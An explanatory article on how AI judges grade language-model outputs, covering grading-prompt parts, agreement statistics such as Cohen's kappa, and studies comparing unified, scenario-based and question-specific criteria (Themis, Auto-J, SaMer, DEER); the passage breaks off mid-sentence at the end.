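# Scenario-specific grading prompts and the reliability of AI judges

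## What a model-based grader is and how its reliability is measured

A model-based grader, also called an autorater, LLM-as-a-judge or simply a judge, is a language model that grades the output of another language model. The judge receives a grading prompt, which contains the instructions, the standard to apply and the answer under review, and it returns a score or a verdict. Since the instructions are ordinary prose, anyone can easily rewrite them for a new purpose. A translation agency can make fidelity to the source text the standard, while an online shop can have the judge check each reply against its returns policy. Because their instructions can differ, two judges built on the same model may grade the same answer differently.

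AI judges became common because the answers of chat assistants are hard to grade in any other way. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses questions such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Good posts can differ in nearly every word, so they are hard to score with fixed rules. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an answer's wording with a reference text, fail for the same reason. People can grade the answers, but this is slow and expensive.

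The study therefore tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a substitute for human judges. It compared GPT-4's preferences with those of 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. With ties excluded, GPT-4 and a human preferred the same answer in 85% of first-turn comparisons, and two humans did so in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Results like these are the usual justification for using a model as a judge, but they hold only for the judges, prompts and kinds of question tested.

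### Three forms of judging

Zheng and colleagues described three forms of judging, and recent handbooks such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teach them.

In pointwise grading, the simplest form of model-based grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. This method scales well because each new system needs only one pass over the questions. However, it can miss small differences between two good answers, and the scores may change with a different judge model.

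Pairwise comparison puts two answers side by side and has the judge pick the better one or declare a tie. This makes small differences easier to detect, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. To address this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

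The last form gives the judge a reference answer to grade against. It suits questions with a right answer, where the judge may otherwise be misled by a plausible mistake. On ten mathematics questions, each run with the candidate answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt. The count fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt contained a reference solution that GPT-4 had written earlier without seeing the candidate answers. Current models are far better at mathematics, so these counts are out of date, but the mechanism has not changed. A reference can also be added to either of the other two forms.

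### The parts of a grading prompt

Here is an invented grading prompt for a shop's customer-support assistant. It is pointwise, with a reference answer.

| Part | Text in the prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Task description | You grade replies from the support assistant of an online shop. Read the customer's message and the reply, then give the reply one score. |
| Criteria | Accuracy: the reply matches the shop's policy. Resolution: the customer knows what to do next. Tone: the reply is polite and does not blame the customer. |
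| Scale | Whole numbers from 1 to 5. |
| Score descriptions | 5: accurate, polite, and the customer can act on it at once. 3: accurate, but a step is missing. 1: states a policy that the shop does not have. |
| Examples | "You have 60 days to send it back." (The policy allows 30.) Score: 1. |
| Reference answer | You can return the headphones within 30 days of delivery, opened or not. Print the label from your order page. |
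| Output format | Return only {"score": n}, where n is the score. |
| Material under review | The customer's message and the assistant's reply. |

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard for documenting judges, lists much the same parts, plus an optional role or persona for the judge. Most of the parts are optional. The shortest prompt printed in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is two sentences long. The judge has to rate a sentence from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive) and return the number in a fixed format. The longest prompt in the paper, for checking answers to hard exam questions, adds grading principles, a five-step procedure, 14 worked examples and a closing reminder of the task.

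The criteria and score descriptions together make up the rubric, a term that *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) takes from education research. The shop's rubric is holistic, meaning that the judge weighs three criteria and returns a single number. With an analytic rubric, the judge would score accuracy, resolution and tone separately, and someone would then have to decide how to combine the three scores. The holistic rubric leaves that decision to the judge.

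A user who writes the whole prompt can change every part except the material under review, but some changes take more work or cause more problems than others. Criteria, score descriptions and examples are the natural place for a shop's own policy, and a user can write them once for all tasks, once per scenario or afresh for each question. A reference answer belongs to one question, so a shop that wants one for every message has to produce thousands. A new scale is easy to write, but its scores can't be compared with last month's. The output format is best left alone unless the software that reads it changes too. Even with a fixed format, judges sometimes return verdicts that can't be read. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research-integrity norms, had two judges grade the same 21,600 responses. GPT-5.5 returned a readable verdict on 99.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.7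 on 95.5%, which left 979 responses without a usable grade from Claude.

### Measures of agreement

People who call a judge reliable may mean any of four things. Consistency is how often the judge gives the same verdict on the same answer when someone repeats the run, rewords the prompt or changes the layout. Agreement between judges is how closely one model's verdicts match another's. Human agreement is how closely the judge's verdicts match those of human raters, and it usually stands in for accuracy. Strictness, the opposite of leniency, is how readily the judge fails an answer or marks it down.

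Suppose the shop's judge gives a plain pass or fail to 100 replies, and a human supervisor grades the same replies.

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge passes | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of replies on which the two verdicts match, here (70 + 10) / 100 = 0.80. A judge that passed every reply regardless of its content would score only slightly lower, at 0.75.

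Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement pₒ and the agreement pₑ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here the judge passes 85% and the human 75%, so pₑ = 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675, and κ = (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) ≈ 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets exactly 0. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) labels a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and 0.6 or higher "substantial", so the 80% agreement in this example is only "fair".

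Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement: α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It also handles more than two raters and numerical scales, where a 4 against a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For the 100 replies, alpha is also 0.38.

The judge and the human differ on 20 replies in the table, and 15 of those are false passes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of disagreements that are false passes, which is 75% here. A shop that uses the judge to catch bad replies might care more that the judge passed 15 of the 25 replies the human failed.

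For scores on a scale, three more measures are common.

- Signed bias is the average of judge score minus human score. A positive value means that the judge is lenient on average.
- Mean absolute error is the average size of that difference with the sign ignored.
- Rank correlation compares only the order in which judge and human place the answers. Kendall's tau, one version, takes the pairs of answers that both raters order the same way, subtracts the pairs that they order oppositely, and divides by the total number of pairs (with an adjustment for ties). Spearman's rho, another version, correlates the ranks themselves.

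Signed bias can mislead on its own because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared how judges and VADER, an older program that rates sentiment from word lists, scored sentences on a scale from 1 to 7. VADER's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, leaving an average bias of 0.05 points, slightly smaller than the judges' 0.07. But its mean absolute error was 1.18 points, compared with 0.37 for the judges.

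Rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because it does not measure calibration, which is whether a judge's 3 means the same as a human's 3. Huynh and colleagues use Kendall's tau because judges often compress or shift their scores relative to people's, and tau is unaffected by either. A judge that marks every essay exactly one point below the human therefore gets a perfect tau.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict. Suppose a judge and a human both pass the same 96 of 100 replies, and each passes 2 that the other fails. They agree on 96% of replies, but chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is slightly below zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason. Because its validation sets are lopsided by design, it relies on raw agreement, which was 98% in one set, and on two coefficients that are less sensitive to the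 imbalance.

Raw agreement and kappa can also differ because they are calculated on different sets of items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and found kappa 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 0.849 and kappa was 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but that would only reduce 0.849 to a kappa of about 0.77. Their raw figure excludes every comparison that the human called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so the two numbers probably describe different sets of items. Such a gap is hard to interpret without knowing how each figure treats ties.

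### Good on one measure, bad on another

In the same experiment, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the clearest case of a consistent but poor judge. Its test-retest reliability was 0.992, the highest that Norman and colleagues measured, meaning that it almost always gave the same verdict when run again on the same pair. It also had the worst position bias of the 21 judges, with the share of wins for the first-placed answer 19 percentage points away from one half. High repeatability does not rule out such bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct labels, Qwen 3 8B's kappa was 0.289.

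Two model judges can agree with each other more often than either agrees with human annotators. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same decision on 96.3% of some 20,500 responses (κ = 0.942). In an audit of 1,000 responses, GPT-5.5 matched the majority of three human annotators on 90.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. The comparison is rough because the sample sizes differ, but it suggests that the judges share some of their mistakes.

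A judge that is unreliable on single answers may still rank systems well. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on nine models' answers to trivia questions. Mistral 7B, a small model, had mediocre agreement with humans on individual answers, scoring 66 on Scott's pi (a statistic related to kappa, here multiplied by 100). A crude check for whether the reply contained the reference answer scored 64. Yet both put the nine models in almost the same order as the humans did, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a very strict teacher who marks everyone down but still ranks the class correctly. Conversely, some judges that agreed with humans on over 90% of answers gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. A judge like Mistral 7B may therefore be good enough for choosing between two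 models, but not for deciding whether a particular reply should go out to a customer.

Judges with similar accuracy can differ in strictness. Vaugrante and Hagendorff built 60 judges from ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, and had each mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. On the 124 answers where at least 90% of the judges, but not all, agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false fail and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass. The accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because wherever at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed, their majority verdict became the correct label, so a mistake shared by nearly all of them would have counted as right.

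A grader's agreement with humans is limited by how far people agree with each other. In the trivia study, individual humans matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. For the ratings Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected, Krippendorff's alpha among human raters was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. Agreement of 85% is therefore as good as one can expect on MT-Bench, but poor on trivia.

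### How many studies check their judge

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) extracted data from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 3,334 on text generation. Of these, 679 used a judge, and 254 explicitly compared it with human ratings. That is 37.4% of the papers that used a judge and 7.6% of all 3,334. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite this source when they write that fewer than 8% of text-generation studies that use a judge explicitly validate it against human judgment, but that percentage is a share of all the text-generation papers. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract gives the figure only as "fewer than 8% of papers".

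A little over a third of the papers that use a judge report checking it against human raters. Language models read the papers to produce this count, and on a sample of 90, human readers agreed with the model in 88.9% of cases about whether a comparison was present. These checks matter more each year because the share of text-generation papers using a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Many of the missing checks would have taken little extra work, since 179 papers used both a judge and human raters without comparing them, and in 76% of those papers the two had graded at least one criterion in common.

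Testing of judges looks no more thorough in medicine, where *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a median of two human evaluators per study and none in at least a quarter of the studies. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that users often assume earlier work has validated a judge and apply it to new tasks without retesting it. Rewriting the prompt raises the same problem even when the task stays the same. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that reordering a rubric's items or changing how the evaluation is framed in effect creates a new measuring instrument, which needs its own test.

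## Prompts for all tasks, for one scenario and for one question

The criteria in a grading prompt may apply to every task, to one type of task or to a single question. A unified prompt uses the same text for every task. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used one for its comparison models. It lists factors for the judge to consider, such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, whether the user wants a poem or a proof. A scenario-based prompt contains criteria for the type of request, such as translation or customer support. A question-specific prompt contains criteria that a person or a model wrote for one question.

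Suppose a customer asks an online shop whether opened headphones can go back. The three kinds of prompt might treat the reply like this:

| Prompt | Example of a criterion | Work for 10,000 different messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unified | The reply is accurate and helpful. | One set of criteria |
| Scenario-based | The reply matches the shop's returns policy. | One set per scenario, and 10,000 decisions about which set applies |
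| Question-specific | The reply says that opened headphones can go back within 30 days of delivery. | 10,000 sets of criteria |

A unified prompt needs no further work once it is written. A scenario-based prompt needs a list of scenarios, criteria for each, and a classifier, which is a model that sorts incoming requests into the scenarios. A shop that uses its judge only for customer-support replies doesn't need the classifier, because the scenario never changes. Question-specific prompts take the most work, but how much depends on whether the same questions come back. Criteria for a benchmark can be reused for years because every new model gets the same questions, whereas a shop would keep needing new criteria because its customers write something new every day.

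Very specific criteria also start to resemble reference answers. The last criterion in the table gives the returns policy, so the judge only has to check whether the reply states it.

### The argument for tailoring

The argument for tailored prompts has three premises:

1. Good answers to different tasks meet different standards.
2. A judge that receives no criteria applies some of its own.
3. Written criteria move the judge from its own standard to the intended one.

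Standards differ between tasks. *SaMer* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that originality matters in creative writing, while accuracy and practicality matter in answers to technical questions. Standards can also conflict. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses separate criteria for ten scenarios. An answer to a factual question has to be true, but an answer in a reading-comprehension task has to match the supplied text, even if the text is wrong or out of date. If a user supplies an article from 1990 and asks how many planets it lists, "nine" is right by the reading-comprehension criteria but might fail by the factual ones.

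*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a judge applying its own standard. A user had asked for an executive summary of a marketing agency's website. One answer was a complete one-paragraph summary. The other was a long report with headings and bullet points that broke off mid-sentence. Qwen3-8B, given no criteria, chose the long answer as more comprehensive and better structured, and failed to detect that the end was missing. Liu and colleagues picked this case to make a point, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. A judge's own standard may also have advantages. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's critiques were shorter without criteria but picked up details that the criteria did not cover.

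The third premise is the one that needs evidence, because a judge can read a criterion and still fail to apply it. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a user asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is greater. The answer correctly finds that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, but then concludes that 9.11 is the greater number. Four judges graded it with the same prompt, which listed accuracy first among seven criteria. GPT-4 gave the answer 1 out of 5, and Themis, which Hu and colleagues had trained as a judge, gave it 2. Qwen-max noticed the wrong conclusion but gave it 3, partly because the steps were clear. Qwen-14B gave it 4, with full marks for accuracy. All four had the right criterion in their prompt but differed in their ability to apply it.

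Criteria can also make a judge worse. When Li and colleagues added scenario criteria to GPT-4's prompt for grading single answers, its performance fell because its critiques followed the list too closely. They mention this as a preliminary finding, without figures. It still supports the need for comparisons that change only the criteria, which most papers proposing a tailored judge do not include.

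### Criteria for each scenario

Li and colleagues' own judge, Auto-J, is an early example of tailoring by scenario. They defined 58 scenarios, from chitchat to legal documents, and wrote 332 criteria by hand. The criteria for planning an event include feasibility and thoroughness, as well as general criteria shared with other scenarios, such as accuracy. A classifier sorted many user requests into the scenarios, and GPT-4 judged answers to those requests with the matching criteria in its prompt. The criteria had made its judgments of single answers worse, so for those GPT-4 wrote one critique with the criteria and one without, then merged the two. Li and colleagues trained Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model, on the results.

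However, Li and colleagues left the criteria out of Auto-J's own prompt because versions that received them in training often just paraphrased them. Auto-J uses the same prompt for every scenario and has to infer the right standard from the request. In pairwise comparisons it matched the human preference in 55.0% of cases, against 62.3% for GPT-4 and 29.8% for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, the model it was built from. A comparison counted only if the judge gave the same verdict with the responses in both orders. The improvement over LLaMA-2 is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the scenario criteria, since Auto-J also learned from GPT-4 how to judge in general.

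SaMer chooses its criteria afresh for each request. Feng and colleagues defined 36 scenarios and 42 dimensions, which is their word for criteria, and three graduate students decided which dimensions each scenario needs. After training on 135,402 pairs of answers, SaMer predicts which dimensions apply to a new request, scores the answer on each one, and gives each a weight. The overall score S is the weighted sum of the dimension scores sᵢ:

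S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where the weights add up to 1.

A hypothetical answer might score 5 for creativity, 2 for accuracy and 4 for clarity. With weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, which might suit a short story, its overall score is 4.4. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which might suit a factual question, it is 2.9. The weights that SaMer learned look sensible, since creativity counts most in creative writing and logic counts most in legal documents.

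Feng and colleagues also tested how well models choose dimensions. On requests like those in SaMer's training data, 74.8% of the dimensions SaMer chose were on the students' list, and it chose 72.3% of the dimensions on that list. GPT-4o's figures were 63.4% and 38.1%, so it left out most of the dimensions the students considered relevant. But SaMer had been trained on the same lists. On 108 requests from another dataset, human raters were almost evenly split, preferring GPT-4o's selection to SaMer's in 48% of cases.

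It is hard to tell whether this flexibility improves the final verdicts. The closest comparison is with ArmoRM, a judge with a fixed set of dimensions that also served as SaMer's starting point. SaMer did better on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests (81.4% against 76.7%), and worse on Preference Bench (83.5% against 86.9%). On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can detect answers that don't follow the instruction, SaMer was more accurate on one subset (87% against 67%) and less accurate on another (54% against 77%). SaMer also had extra training, so its gains can't be credited to the flexible dimensions alone.

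### Criteria for each question

HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, shows how much work it takes experts to write question-specific criteria. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for the individual conversations, an average of about 185 per physician. Another part of the benchmark works more like a scenario-based prompt and applies 34 shared criteria to 3,671 examples. Several physicians validated these criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as sending a patient to emergency care.

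Applying detailed criteria still takes judgment. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which has 2,593 criteria for research tasks, compared three AI judges with human annotators on whether an answer met each criterion. Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.76 on macro F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives each type of verdict equal weight however often it occurs. The paper reports 0.709 for HealthBench on the same measure. The best agreement between humans was at least 12 points higher than the best judge's agreement with humans.

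Few organisations can hire 262 physicians, so researchers have tried using language models to write the criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared scores based on machine-written criteria with scores based on human-written ones for the same questions. Spearman's rho was between 0.331 and 0.545, so the two kinds of criteria often ranked answers quite differently. The correlation was highest when the model that wrote the criteria could see human-written criteria for similar questions. This approach reduces the experts' work, but someone still has to write the examples.

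Liu and colleagues go further and write the criteria after looking at the answers. They started with 3,000 pairs of answers for which the preferred one was known. A large model, Qwen3-235B, described the strengths and faults of each answer, with quotations as evidence, and turned the differences into a short list of criteria. They kept a list only if a judge that used it picked the preferred answer. Then they trained a smaller model to write such lists for new pairs. For the marketing agency's website, the smaller model wrote that the summary must not break off in mid-sentence and must not have headings or bullet points that nobody asked for. With these two rules, the judge chose the short answer.

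To see what the extra analysis contributes, Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in three ways on three sets of human preferences.

| Criteria | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| From a model trained on criteria written in one step | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| From a model trained on criteria based on a comparison of the answers | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

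Criteria written in one step helped on RewardBench but hardly at all on the other two sets. Criteria based on comparing the two answers helped on all three. However, a model that finds the decisive difference between two answers has already done much of the judging. The rule about breaking off in mid-sentence is there only because one of the answers did so, and a different pair of answers to the same request would get different rules. Such criteria work for choosing between two answers, but a shop can't use them to score this month's replies and next month's by the same standard.

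### Comparisons between degrees of tailoring

Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared scenario-level and question-level criteria directly in *Praetor*. Their judge, also called Praetor, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 947,000 graded examples. A language model wrote criteria for each question under a general guideline that covers instruction following, correctness and suitable style. For comparison, they trained a second version with one shared set of criteria for each of nine question types, such as coding or writing.

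The correlation between Praetor's scores and the benchmark scores was 0.76 with question-level criteria and 0.73 with shared criteria. In pairwise comparisons, Praetor matched the benchmark labels in 65.7% of cases with question-level criteria and 63.4% with shared criteria. The advantage is consistent but small. Replacing the underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B, with Mistral-7B lowered both figures by about as much, to 0.73 and 64.1%. Nine broad types may also be a weak version of scenario-based grading, since "writing" covers both poems and resignation letters. The comparison concerns the criteria in the training data, so it doesn't show what happens when someone rewrites the prompt of a judge that has already been trained.

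*DEER* (2025), which tests AI systems that write long research reports, did change the prompt. It measured how closely five AI judges matched human experts as the judges' prompts became more detailed. Two experts in the relevant field rated each of 45 reports. The first prompt gave the judges no criteria. Later prompts added general dimensions such as analytical soundness, then a fixed list of detailed items for research reports, and finally guidance that an expert had written for the particular task.

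| Judge's instructions | Rank correlation with experts (Spearman) | Pairwise agreement with experts | Agreement between judges (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No criteria | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| General dimensions added | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Detailed items for all reports added | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance for the task added | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

The detailed items, which correspond to scenario-level criteria, did not improve on the general dimensions. (A later section covers the problems of giving a judge many criteria at once.) The guidance for the particular task raised rank correlation the most and also made the judges agree more with each other. The smaller differences in rank correlation mean little, since the five judges varied by 0.06 to 0.17 around each average.

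But besides adjusting the standard, the guidance gave the judge statements to check against the report, and these draw on expert knowledge that the judge may lack. A judge might do better because of this added knowledge, much as it would with a reference answer. DEER is therefore good evidence that expert notes on each task help, but weaker evidence that changing the criteria alone would help.

### How Themis works

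Themis, which is different from a 2024 evaluator with the same name, is the most fully documented judge with scenario-based prompts. Hu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba Cloud, published it in February 2025. They used a prompt for each scenario because, in their view, a single prompt for all tasks gives the judge too little context, and criteria for each question are hard to produce automatically.

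They built it in five steps:

1. They drafted a list of 15 scenarios, had a model such as GPT-4 suggest changes, and settled on ten. These are factual questions, open questions, mathematics, creative writing, professional writing, rewriting, translation, reading comprehension, role-playing and programming.
2. They wrote seven to nine criteria for each scenario in the same way, 81 in total, and listed them in order of importance. Translation begins with faithfulness to the original, and programming with correct code.
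3. They labelled 18,874 requests by hand and trained a classifier with 7 billion parameters to recognise the scenarios.
4. They wrote a template into which the software inserts the name, definition and criteria of the scenario that the classifier has chosen.
5. They had GPT-4 grade answers with the completed prompts, and trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 14,010 of the resulting records. This model is Themis.

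The template has five parts. It starts with a task description that contains the criteria, then explains the five possible scores, from 1 for an answer with major flaws to 5 for an excellent one. The request and the answer follow, then a grading procedure, and finally the output format.

The judge has some freedom in how it uses the list of 81 criteria. After recalling them, it picks the ones that matter most for the request and adds any others it considers necessary. It then scores each one and combines the scores using weights it chooses. The same mathematics prompt may therefore lead to different criteria for different problems. Judges using the same template can also weigh an answer's faults and merits differently. In the 9.11 example, GPT-4 gave the wrong conclusion more weight than everything else, while Qwen-max let the clear explanation partly make up for it.

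### The cost of a wrong scenario

Hu and colleagues tested the classifier on 683 real requests, and it chose the right scenario for 93.1% of them, so about 47 would have received the wrong criteria. None of the requests appear to concern rewriting or programming, so the 93.1% covers only eight of the ten scenarios. Auto-J's classifier was right on 72.55% of its test requests, but its task was harder because it had to choose between many more scenarios and had only 2,383 training examples.

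Neither paper measures what a wrong choice does to the grade, but a rough calculation is possible. Let c be the classifier's accuracy, T the judge's human agreement with the right criteria and M its agreement with the wrong ones. Overall agreement is then

A = cT + (1 − c)M.

Suppose a unified prompt gives 76% agreement and a prompt with the wrong scenario's criteria gives 70%. These numbers are invented, as are the two values of T in the next table.

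| Prompt and classifier | If the right criteria give 80% | If the right criteria give 77% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unified prompt, no classifier | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Scenario-based, classifier always right | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| Scenario-based, classifier right on 93.1% | 79.3% | 76.5% |
| Scenario-based, classifier right on 72.55% | 77.3% | 75.1% |

Even a mediocre classifier is useful if the right criteria help a lot. If U is the unified prompt's agreement, the break-even point is c = (U − M) / (T − M). This is 60% in the middle column but about 86% in the last column, where a classifier as accurate as Auto-J's would produce worse grades than a unified prompt. An organisation considering a longer list of scenarios has to weigh the benefit of finer criteria against the extra sorting errors.

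The average also doesn't show that some errors do more harm than others. Grading a mathematics problem by the factual-question criteria probably does little harm, because accuracy comes first in both lists. Grading a reading-comprehension task by those criteria is worse, because the judge may mark down an answer for repeating a false statement from the text. These errors could also affect the same users repeatedly if their requests look like those of another scenario.

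### Human agreement across scenarios

Hu and colleagues compared Themis with human scores on two test sets. Alignbench has 683 real requests with five answers each, and SynUI has 2,000 machine-written requests with two answers each. Their measure gives 1 for an exact match with the human score, 0.25 for a difference of one point and 0 otherwise. Themis reached 0.559 on Alignbench and 0.582 on SynUI. GPT-4, its teacher, reached 0.595 and 0.590, and Qwen-14B, a model of the same size without Themis's training, reached 0.366 and 0.437. Themis came close to GPT-4 on SynUI, whose requests resemble its training data, and was slightly further behind on Alignbench. In a live service that compares pairs of chat replies, Themis was right on 71.8% of 397 test cases and GPT-4 on 76.6%. Later improvements raised Themis to 75.3%.

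The human annotators had the same scenario criteria and score descriptions as the judges. This is a fair way to test whether a judge can apply a given standard, but it doesn't show whether ordinary users would apply that standard.

The results for single scenarios vary far more than the averages. The columns headed "with reference" show the change when the judge also received a reference answer.

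| Scenario | Alignbench | With reference | SynUI | With reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions | 0.484 | +0.092 | 0.548 | +0.013 |
| Open questions | 0.791 | +0.006 | 0.616 | +0.101 |
| Mathematics | 0.522 | +0.067 | 0.433 | +0.022 |
| Creative writing | 0.560 | −0.010 | 0.659 | +0.039 |
| Professional writing | 0.697 | −0.001 | 0.566 | +0.059 |
| Rewriting | not tested | not tested | 0.538 | +0.020 |
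| Translation | 0.510 | +0.135 | 0.556 | −0.017 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.449 | +0.064 | 0.702 | −0.013 |
| Role-playing | 0.689 | +0.016 | 0.653 | −0.063 |
| Programming | not tested | not tested | 0.623 | −0.052 |
| All | 0.559 | +0.059 | 0.582 | +0.002 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that Themis does well on open-ended tasks and less well on closed ones, where an answer is right or wrong. Mathematics and factual questions fit this pattern on both test sets. Reading comprehension has the lowest score on Alignbench but the highest on SynUI, so the choice of requests seems to matter as much as the scenario.

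Hu and colleagues also found that Themis agreed with humans most in scenarios where the graded answers were good, with a correlation of 0.822 on Alignbench and 0.426 on SynUI. They infer that models are best at judging tasks they can do themselves. A simpler reason may be that a judge that leans towards 4 will agree with people more often in scenarios where most answers deserve a 4. An early version of Themis had this bias, because about 56% of its training records had a score of 4. Hu and colleagues removed many of these records, and the average error fell from 1.068 to 0.908 points, but they don't report whether any of the bias remained.

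### Reference answers in closed and open scenarios

On Alignbench, reference answers raised the agreement score by an average of 0.090 in closed scenarios and 0.007 in open ones. Hu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a judge may mark down a good story because it looks nothing like the reference.

The two averages look more clear-cut than the data behind them. Hu and colleagues grouped the scenarios by Themis's scores without a reference. The four scenarios with clearly below-average scores make up the closed group, and the three with clearly above-average scores make up the open group. The closed group therefore includes translation, which has many good answers and only 50 test cases, while creative writing is left out of the open group. The finding could also mean that references help where the judge was doing badly.

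SynUI gives the idea little support. Open questions gained the most there, at 0.101, while factual questions gained only 0.013. The quality of the references may be part of the reason, since people had revised the ones for Alignbench, but SynUI used GPT-4's answers unedited. The safest reading is that a checked reference helps with factual questions and mathematics.

### A design choice without a test

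None of these results shows that scenario-based prompts are better than unified ones. Hu and colleagues argue for scenario-based prompts, but they gave every judge the same ones, so their results compare only models. They justify their list of scenarios by its overlap with the use cases that Meta had defined for testing Llama 3, where seven of the ten scenarios have a direct counterpart. This overlap suggests that the list is reasonable, but it doesn't measure agreement with humans.

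Hu and colleagues also trained ten judges, each on 800 records from a single scenario, and tested each on all ten scenarios. Training on professional writing records improved grading in every scenario, while training on translation or programming records made the judge worse at grading that same task. They blame flaws in the machine-written records. The experiment concerns training, not prompts, but it raises doubt about whether every scenario needs its own kind of judging.

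A proper test would require few resources. Researchers would have the same model grade the same answers twice, once with a unified prompt and once with the scenario's criteria, and compare both sets of grades with human ones. The human graders should not see the scenario criteria, since this would favour the scenario-based prompt.

### Trained judges and unfamiliar prompts

Tailoring a prompt works only if the judge can follow it. General chat models mostly can, but a model trained specifically as a judge may not. Auto-J returned no valid grades when Hu and colleagues gave it Themis's prompts. CritiqueLLM, another trained judge, completed the task for only about 70% of the records.

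Auto-J's training helps to explain its failure. It was trained on prompts without criteria and always graded single answers on a scale from 1 to 10, whereas Themis's prompts have a long list of criteria, a five-point scale and a four-step procedure. Hu and colleagues suggest a more general cause. They think training on thousands of records with the same wording encourages a model to memorise the prompt instead of learning to read it. They also warn that the comparison is a rough guide at best, because trained judges depend so much on their original prompts.

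A trained judge sometimes returns a valid score on the wrong scale. Leng and colleagues tested CritiqueLLM, which supports only ten-point scales, on benchmarks with five-point scales. On their version of Alignbench, with criteria in the prompt, CritiqueLLM distinguished better answers from worse ones about as well as Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the benchmark scores, compared with 0.68 for Qwen2.5-7B. But CritiqueLLM did not adjust to the new scale, and its scores were off by 2.16 points on average, compared with 0.94 for Qwen2.5-7B.

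Even judges designed for custom criteria can perform poorly. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), Prometheus 2, a judge built to accept a user's own rubric, did worse than Qwen2.5-7B with a basic prompt on all but one dataset. ShieldGemma, a model for detecting harmful content, performed close to random guessing. Questions that did not appear in a judge's training can also lower its accuracy, as *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found for nearly all the trained judges it tested.

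Themis had the same limitation at first, and its early users asked to write their own criteria and scales. To make this possible without paying for more GPT-4 grades, Hu and colleagues altered the existing training records in three ways:

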